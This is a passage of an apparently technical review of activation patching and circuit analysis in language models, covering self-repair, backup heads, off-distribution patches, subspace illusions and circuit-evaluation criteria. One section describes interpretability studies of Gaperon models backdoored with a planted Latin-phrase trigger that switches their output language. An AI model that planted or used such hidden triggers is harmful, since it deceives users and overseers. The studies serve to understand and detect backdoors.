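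To learn what one group of these heads did, Oh and Demberg patched only its attention patterns. In one experiment, the patterns came from a prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, so that the answer was the first object mentioned. The logit for "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. In a control experiment, the patterns came from a prompt that changed the objects but not the boxes or the swap. The logit for "egg", one of the new objects, rose by only 0.26. So the patterns carried the answer's position rather than its identity.

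### A circuit with no dominant early heads

The Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, learned during training to switch from English to French or German after a planted trigger, a particular three-word Latin phrase. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched heads between prompts with real and fake triggers, and then between prompts in English and prompts in another language. For each language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both experiments, far more than chance would produce. This suggests that the trigger uses heads that already help determine the output language. Ablating the shared heads supported this for German, but had no significant effect for French in the two larger models.

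Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Heads in the early layers gather the trigger's tokens at the last position, but restoring any single head recovered no more than about 3% of the effect, and restoring the top ten together recovered only 20 to 25%. Restoring the last MLP layer recovered about 63%. A search limited to attention heads, like the one in GPT-2 small, would have missed this layer. But the layer's saved activation already includes the results of everything before it, so the 63% can't be attributed to that layer alone.

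The two studies also had different results for the later heads. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, Lasnier and colleagues found their clearest overlap in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that contributed positively. The experiments used different corrupted prompts, replacement values and metrics, any of which could explain the difference.

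## Components that matter but show little effect when patched alone

Wang and colleagues found eight of the 26 heads in the Mary and John circuit only after removing three others. Most types of head in the circuit had several members, so they ablated all three Name Movers (the heads that copy "Mary" to the output) at once to check for any they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

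### Backup heads

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching into the logits with the Name Movers still ablated. They named the eight heads with the largest direct effects Backup Name Movers. Only four of the eight behaved much like Name Movers in the intact model, so a backup head doesn't have to normally do the same thing as the head it replaces. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

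Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured how the effects of single heads change when the Name Movers are missing. They replaced activations with those from sentences containing three unrelated names. The table gives the drop in logit difference from corrupting one head, so a negative number means corrupting it improved the answer.

| Head | Name Movers intact | Name Movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
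| L10H2 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 (backup) | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 (Negative Name Mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

L10H2 becomes more useful, as we would expect of a backup. The other two go from hurting the answer to helping it. One of them, L10H7, is the copy-suppression head. It has less to suppress without the Name Movers, so part of what looks like a takeover is this head opposing the answer less, although that doesn't explain why it starts to help. The three backups whose effects hardly change when the Name Movers are removed are among the four that most resemble the Name Movers.

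Larger groups of heads interact too. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues did not know whether other models and tasks would show the same compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

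"The Hydra Effect" measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes after replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt and letting later layers respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because the replacement should also disrupt later layers that rely on the original output, making the total effect at least as large.

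To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the contributions of most other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

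In the intact model, several later MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When ablation stopped an attention layer from raising that logit, these MLP layers also responded, by lowering it less.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response tracked the loss most closely at layer 23, where the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. Attention layers compensated more after early ablations, while at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure.

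### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating an entire attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts cover only a narrow range of text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models, using up to a million tokens per model. It defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

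Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the result of ablation. A general correction, such as multiplying every measured effect by three, would therefore not work.

Some of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. The new divisor S′ is then smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in a logit is

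change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. That figure is for the logit of a single token, and rescaling matters much less for a logit difference because it multiplies a smaller number. If the original logit difference is 3 and the head contributed 0.5 to it, the same rescaling by 1.02 changes the difference by 0.02 × 3 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.45 instead of −0.5, which hides only a tenth of the effect.

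The replacement value matters here too. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had the most effect, replacing its output with a value from other text shrank the normalisation divisor in 91% of cases, and replacing it with zero did so in all of them. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation at its original value during the patch.

They also traced erasure to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of one late head. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

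Rushing and Nanda are somewhat reassured that self-repair is usually incomplete. A few components have much larger effects than the rest, so they should still stand out even if ablation reveals only part of their effect. Components near the cut-off could be missed. However, this argument relies on averages over ordinary text. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the model compensated almost fully for the loss of three of its most important heads.

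### Dropout and other explanations

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can work without them. But Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout and the model still repaired itself, which is strong evidence against dropout as a general explanation. Dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

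More recent evidence suggests that dropout might even prevent one kind of compensation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that dropout in these models may be the reason.

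To check that one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it often made the next layer add something in the missing direction instead, especially early in the network. They caution that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state and that this response may be a separate form of self-repair.

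The tendency of one layer to reverse the output of the layer before it develops during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, this reversal was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. It also happens without any ablation, so a layer can have a small total effect simply because the next layer removes much of its output.

If dropout isn't needed, it is unclear what a model gains from surviving damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour robust networks. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in a running guess at the next token. A late head that can copy names would then do so whenever earlier heads have not already copied them. As support, they note that the backup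 heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and that they start copying names when an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers distinguish two ways an effect can survive the removal of one of its causes. In overdetermination, several causes are active and each is enough by itself, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same time. The OR unit works this way. In preemption, one cause acts and stops another from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's never hits the bottle, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown.

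Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In 2024, he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. With preemption, a researcher can ablate the components already found and look for others that now have an effect, as Wang and colleagues did. With overdetermination, there may be no first component from which to start this search. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 experiments, and testing every set of three would take 487,344. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component to the set at a time.

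Mueller also writes that simple ablation would reveal the preempting cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. The bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so removing her throw would show no effect. The Mary and John sentence comes close to this, with a loss of only 5%. Wang and colleagues had found the Name Movers by path patching into the logits, which kept the backups from responding by freezing every other head.

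A component can also matter within a circuit without affecting the output when patched, because causal dependence is not always transitive. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

Mueller illustrates the consequences with a circuit in Pythia 70M that continues numbered lists. The circuit contained a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but the diagram showed nothing feeding into it. He repeated the search using the feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's answer. This revealed earlier features for particular numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences. It also revealed features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the choice of prompts more than the way the model counts.

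### The states that single patches reach

Self-repair makes a head's effect look small because other components respond to the patch. A different problem arises when one head's effect depends on another head's output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching each head separately can miss this dependence entirely.

Take two components, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Let a and b be the changes in their outputs from the clean run, each summarised as one number, and suppose that B responds to A according to b = a/2. Single patches can then reach only two lines of states:

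- If we patch A, B recomputes, so the state stays on the line b = a/2.
- If we patch B, A keeps its clean output, so the state stays on the line a = 0.

Now compare two possible formulas for the change in the logit difference:

Y = a + b

Y = a + b + 3a(b − a/2)

The extra term in the second formula is zero on both lines, because b − a/2 is zero on the first and a is zero on the second. The two formulas therefore give the same effect for any single patch, whatever its size. But if we patch both components at once and set a = b = 1, the first formula gives 2 and the second gives 3.5.

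How much single patches miss depends on how A affects B and on the number of components. Kadu and colleagues considered formulas with terms up to the third power and straight-line connections like the one above. For two components, such a formula has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. For five components, they determine 16 out of 56 and leave 71.4% undetermined. Only terms of the fifth power or higher can go completely undetected if A's output passes through a normalisation step, and none can if it passes through a softmax.

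In real networks, the states don't lie exactly on lines. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. The states were scattered enough for single patches to give some information about every term up to the third power, though this information was often weak. In 171 runs, the interaction that would vanish on both lines was more than ten times larger, in mean square, across the states reached by joint patching than across those reached by single patches. Single patches could therefore easily miss such an interaction, though the result doesn't show that these models contain one.

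### The four-point contrast

Kadu and colleagues propose measuring the interaction directly with four outputs:

T = Y(both) − Y(A only, B held clean) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

The words in brackets show which components receive a replacement output. Ordinary single patching gives only the last two of these outputs, because B normally recomputes its output when A is patched. If the effects of A and B add up, T is zero and B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed.

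For the OR unit, the inputs A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and their replacements are both 0. The output is 0 if we replace both inputs and 1 otherwise, so T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. T is the same if we start from the corrupted prompt, because we calculate it from the same four states.

T requires B to be held clean, which affects what it can detect. The table compares the OR unit with a simple backup and a simple eraser. In both the backup and the eraser, A is 1 on the clean prompt and the output is A + B. The backup computes B = 1 − A, so it is active only when A is missing, and the eraser computes B = −A. Replacing a component sets it to 0.

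| Wiring | Replace neither | Replace A, B recomputes | Replace A, B held clean | Replace B | Replace both | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing A has no effect in any of the three cases when B can recompute. But T identifies only the OR unit, because in the other two cases the output is the sum of A and B, and all the compensation comes from a change in what B writes. If we let B recompute in the run that replaces only A, the contrast is −1 in all three cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also let later heads recompute when they measured interactions between heads, but they define the interaction with the opposite sign.

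### Does a Name Mover's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues applied the four-point contrast to the connection from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. They tested whether changing an S-Inhibition head would change a Name Mover's measured effect on the logit difference. They paired each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the three Name Movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations gave usable results. For each one, they tested 256 pairs of replacement outputs.

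In the median run, the typical size of T (its root mean square) was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The median size across runs was about 0.007 logits. T could be larger for single states, and the largest T in the median run was 17.4% of the typical effect.

They then registered a plan for a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The plan required the typical T to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. Both criteria held in all eight templates. The first was easy to meet, since 0.10 logits is more than ten times the earlier median. The second was stricter but still fairly generous. The full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of the range is about 6.5% of the typical effect.

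The plan also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, but this remained unresolved. Only 111 of the 268 contrasts for these heads exceeded the computation's numerical noise by the required factor of ten, compared with all 281 for the heads in the circuit. Because the plan required every criterion to be met, Kadu and colleagues still class the overall result as exploratory.

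They also could not have calculated T from single patches. When they fitted a formula with terms up to the third power to single-patch data, its predictions of T had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

The small contrast is consistent with the circuit Wang and colleagues described. In that circuit, the S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend and therefore what they write, whereas Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Movers' outputs. Letting the later head recompute can make a large difference. For example, the effect of L10H7 halved when Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled S-Inhibition head L8H6. Separating the two kinds of dependence for a pair of heads requires all five runs in the table, including both versions of the run that replaces only A.

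## Large effects that do not show membership

Self-repair can hide a component that matters, but patching can also make a component look like part of a mechanism when it isn't. A patch can change the answer in ways that have little to do with how the model normally produces it. A large effect therefore shows only that the component belongs to the circuit in the weakest sense, which is that changing it changes the output on the prompts tested.

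### Damage that looks like recovery

In the Mary and John example, a patch that damaged the computation scored 0.5 because it lowered the wrong name's logit more than the right one's. Adding an answer that is wrong on both prompts helps to expose this. Suppose we patch a component from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and get these logits:

| Run on the Colosseum prompt | Rome | Paris | Berlin | Paris − Rome | Paris − Berlin |
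|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 10 | 4 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Patch that carries the landmark | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Patch that does damage | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches greatly increase the Paris logit minus the Rome logit, but only the patch that carries the landmark increases the Paris logit minus the Berlin logit. The probability of Paris is less useful for telling the patches apart. If these three cities were the only possible answers, the damaging patch would raise that probability from 0.2% to 33% just by lowering the Rome logit.

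Corrupted prompts with three unrelated names avoid part of the problem. The model has no strong preference between Mary and John on such a prompt, so a patch can't damage a preference for the wrong name. Noising and ablation still have the problem, because breaking almost any part of the model can lower a logit difference.

### Components that nearly every task needs

The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small matters both for choosing between Mary and John and for recalling facts, as we would expect if later components depend on its output to recognise words at all. The layer's effect is real but doesn't help explain how the model chooses between the names.

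Matched prompts screen out general components whose activations are the same on both prompts, but not the first MLP layer. Its output at the changed word differs because the word differs, and restoring that output is almost the same as putting the original word back in the prompt. Patching this layer is therefore likely to have a large effect with almost any matched pair. Testing it on unrelated tasks would show this.

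A component can be mislabeled even if it matters for only one task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, disabled single transistors in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call the apparent discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

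Suppose a transistor matters only when the processor adds 1 and 1 with another 1 carried over, and that, of the games tested, only Donkey Kong needs that sum while starting. The experiment would correctly show that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor's role is specific to that game. Testing more games might reveal another one that needs the same sum. Feeding the adder different numbers would reveal the role more directly. The equivalent for an attention head is to vary the information it supposedly carries, or to test it on text unrelated to the task, as Wang and colleagues did with random tokens.

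### Activations the network never produces

A patch can insert a value that a component produces on other prompts and still create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer with two neurons whose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally, but patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce such points for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured the activations produced by three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, and found that all three departed from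 the natural distribution.

This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. To show when it is harmful, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three ReLU units. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' activations add up to more than zero. They then added the average difference between class A and class B activations to each class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
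|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to class A. In case 1 the change comes through unit 3, which no natural input activates. In case 2 it comes through unit 1, which some natural class A inputs also activate. Someone who recorded only the answers would count both patches as successes.

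Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations. This eliminates the effect in case 1, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But it also eliminates the effect in case 2, because the correction moves both patched activations to the midpoint of the two class A activations, where all three units are zero. An effect that disappears under this correction may therefore have come through a normal route.

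The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation that is more than two standard deviations from the component's natural distribution, and labels the patch harmful if its effect is also at least a tenth of the original difference. Any unusual activation with a sizeable effect therefore counts as spurious, even if it acts through the normal mechanism.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify misleading successes on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". They planted extra pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had relied on them.

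They scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a misleading success as less natural than a genuine one, so 50% is chance. On the pronoun task, two of the measures scored only 21 to 46%, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. This is possibly because a small, ordinary-looking change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often required a larger change. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses scored 60 to 82% in GPT-2 small, but no more than 50% in Qwen2.5-7B.

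A test of later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each patched run while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges they had on natural prompts with the same answer. If the decision disappeared, it had depended on unusual activity. This test scored 82 to 100% when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the test scored 39 to 70% in the three larger models.

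They also applied the test to unmodified models. No successful patch of a whole activation relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, and with each of the other standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful patches did. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but it leaves unusual combinations largely unexamined. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off flagged 80 to 94% of the out-of-range cases and at most 2.6% of the others.

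### Patching one direction through a dormant pathway

A researcher can also patch a single direction of an activation vector, which changes only the vector's component in that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such a patch can change the model's answer even when patching the whole vector does not.

Here is a simplified version of their example. Let x be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A layer has two neurons: h₁ copies x, and h₂ is always 0. The output also receives x by a direct route that bypasses the layer:

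output = x + 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂

The first neuron distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second neuron could affect the output but never changes, so they call it dormant. Denoising gives these results:

| What we patch | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
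| Both neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Patching the diagonal direction sets the sum h₁ + h₂ to its clean value, 1, and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at its corrupted value, 0, so both neurons equal 0.5. This moves part of the change in h₁ into h₂, which now adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the output. The patch fully restores the behaviour through a layer that normally contributes nothing.

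Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but produces a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues tested MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers but seems to contribute little to the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. Here the patch was meant to make the model act as if the two opening names were swapped. They did the same for the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows the average fall in logit difference, where 100% would remove the model's preference for the right name.

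| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Someone who patched only the trained direction might credit the MLP layer with nearly half of the position signal. Yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream holds up under both comparisons. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the Name Movers' queries ignore it.)

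Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. They found one even after replacing one layer's weights with random numbers.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and raise several objections.

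Removing the disconnected part of a direction can also make a genuine direction look spurious. In the original version of the example, the direct route is a third neuron in the same layer, h₃, which copies x and has an output weight of 1. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the genuine carrier of the signal. But a rise of 2 in h₃ and a fall of 1 in h₂ cancel in the output, so the h₃ direction also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect. If a patch changes x from 1 to 5, the output becomes 5 with the full direction and 1.8 without the disconnected part.

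Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They add that a 50% fall in logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right answer falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. The model in that example is almost undecided. Here the average logit difference was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that a fall of this size matters because several components usually share a signal, and three with this effect would together flip the answer.

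The objection to a second experiment, on facts, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL that, for instance, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. According to Wu and colleagues, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may do no more than produce one answer. The experiment with names, by contrast, used new names and sentence templates for testing.

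The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues flipped the answer in about 4% of cases by patching a direction in the MLP layer, and in about 70% by patching one in the residual stream. The groups disagree about what the MLP result means. Wu and colleagues think a direction that changes the answer reveals how the network distributes information, and they don't find it suspicious that part of the direction is disconnected. Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer could contain two meaningful signals that cancel out, but think it unlikely that this happens in so many layers.

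Makelov and colleagues have the better case on whether the MLP layer belongs to the circuit. The h₃ example undermines the test that removes the disconnected part, but not the comparison with patching the whole layer. h₃ passes that comparison, since patching all three neurons in the example gives an output of 5. But patching all of MLP layer 8 in GPT-2 small transfers none of the position signal.

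Liu and Chen give newer evidence of how often this happens. They trained DAS on the pronoun task in models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, and 81 to 100% of its successes relied mostly on those pathways. So training will use a hidden pathway if an easy one exists.

Unmodified models gave less cause for concern. Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it normally finds and from the direction in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded in 24 to 33% of cases, depending on the task, but none of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, probably because the genuine signal extends over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on subject-verb agreement did rely heavily on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

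### Where to edit a fact

If causal tracing finds the layers where a model stores a fact, editing those layers should be a good way to change the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts for which GPT-J gave the correct answer. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers and then edited those layers one at a time. Their main editing method was ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Meng and colleagues had introduced ROME along with causal tracing.

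The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME nearly always worked, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5% on average, and tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

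Tracing results for single facts can also be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing identified layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on the prompt's wording. These are only a few examples, but that much variation would weaken any correlation between tracing results and editing.

Hase and colleagues defend tracing as a way to find where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt. They argue that this is a different question from where an edit would best alter the answer. An edit at one layer might override information the model has gathered at several others.

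Makelov and colleagues suggest how an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME edits by changing activations along one direction, much as in the diagonal patch. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the editing score fell below 0.001. A successful edit in a layer that tracing did not identify therefore does not necessarily mean that tracing failed, but a successful edit is also poor evidence that tracing found the right place.

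The relationship may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked well in many layers with low tracing scores. The LLaDA result is compatible with the −0.13 that Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J, because they compared different facts at the same layer, while the LLaDA correlation is between the averages of different layers.

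*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how much the strength of an edit matters. Wang and Veitch selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

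They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as an edit trained without restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own. A trained edit can add information that a head never carried, so its success shows what the head's output can control. This result doesn't discredit ordinary patching, which has much less freedom because it inserts only what the component produced on another prompt. DAS falls in between because it inserts natural values but trains the direction.

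### Controls for a large effect

These cases call for four checks before a large effect counts as evidence of a role in the proposed mechanism:

- Report the logits of the right and wrong answers separately, along with at least one answer that is wrong on both prompts. If the patch transfers the right information, the right answer should gain on the unrelated one too.
- Patch the component on unrelated tasks. Similar effects everywhere suggest general support, though an effect on one task alone does not establish the component's role.
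- Compare the component with random ones of the same type, or a set with random sets of the same size. If the intervention involves training, train it just as thoroughly for the random components. The 16 truthfulness heads stood out only until the random heads received equally good edits.
- Measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones, but do not treat a short distance as clearance. Holding later neurons to their natural ranges is a better test where it is practical. For a patch along a single direction, patch the whole component as well.

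## Testing a whole proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26 heads were enough to produce the behaviour together by replacing the outputs of all the other heads with averages over the three-name sentences and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. They also ablated the 26 heads at word positions where the circuit does not use them. The MLP layers kept running, so the test covers only the choice of heads.

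### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. M is the full model, C is the proposed circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference when only C is working. K is a set of components the researcher removes, and ∖ means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
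- **Completeness:** |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small for every set K inside the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still match after the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit components for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. In other words, v must matter in at least one setting.

To see why faithfulness is not enough, suppose a model contains two separate chains, C₁ and C₂. A chain works only if all its components do, and the model outputs 1 if at least one chain works.

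| Proposed circuit | Test | First value | Second value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Faithfulness | F(M) = 1 | F(C₁) = 1 | 0 |
| C₁ | Completeness, K = C₁ | Empty circuit: 0 | Model without C₁: 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | Completeness, K = C₁ | Circuit without C₁: 1 | Model without C₁: 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | Minimality of v in C₁, K empty | Without v: 1 | With v: 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | Minimality of v in C₁, K = C₂ | Without v: 0 | With v: 1 | 1 |

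C₁ alone is perfectly faithful even though it is only half of the mechanism. The completeness test detects the missing half, because removing C₁ leaves nothing in the proposed circuit but leaves C₂ in the model. The last two rows show why the minimality test allows other components to be removed as well. With C₂ intact, no single component of C₁ seems necessary.

Completeness is much harder to establish than minimality because it has to hold for every subset K of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them. Minimality requires just one suitable K for each component, which researchers can search for.

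### The scores for the indirect-object circuit

The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, reaching 87% of it.

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues first let K be a random set of heads or one whole group, such as the Name Movers. All the gaps were small. They then used a greedy search that built K one head at a time, adding whichever of ten random candidates made the gap largest. With the resulting sets removed from both, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets were hard to interpret. One combined two Name Movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, which gives little indication of what the circuit is missing.

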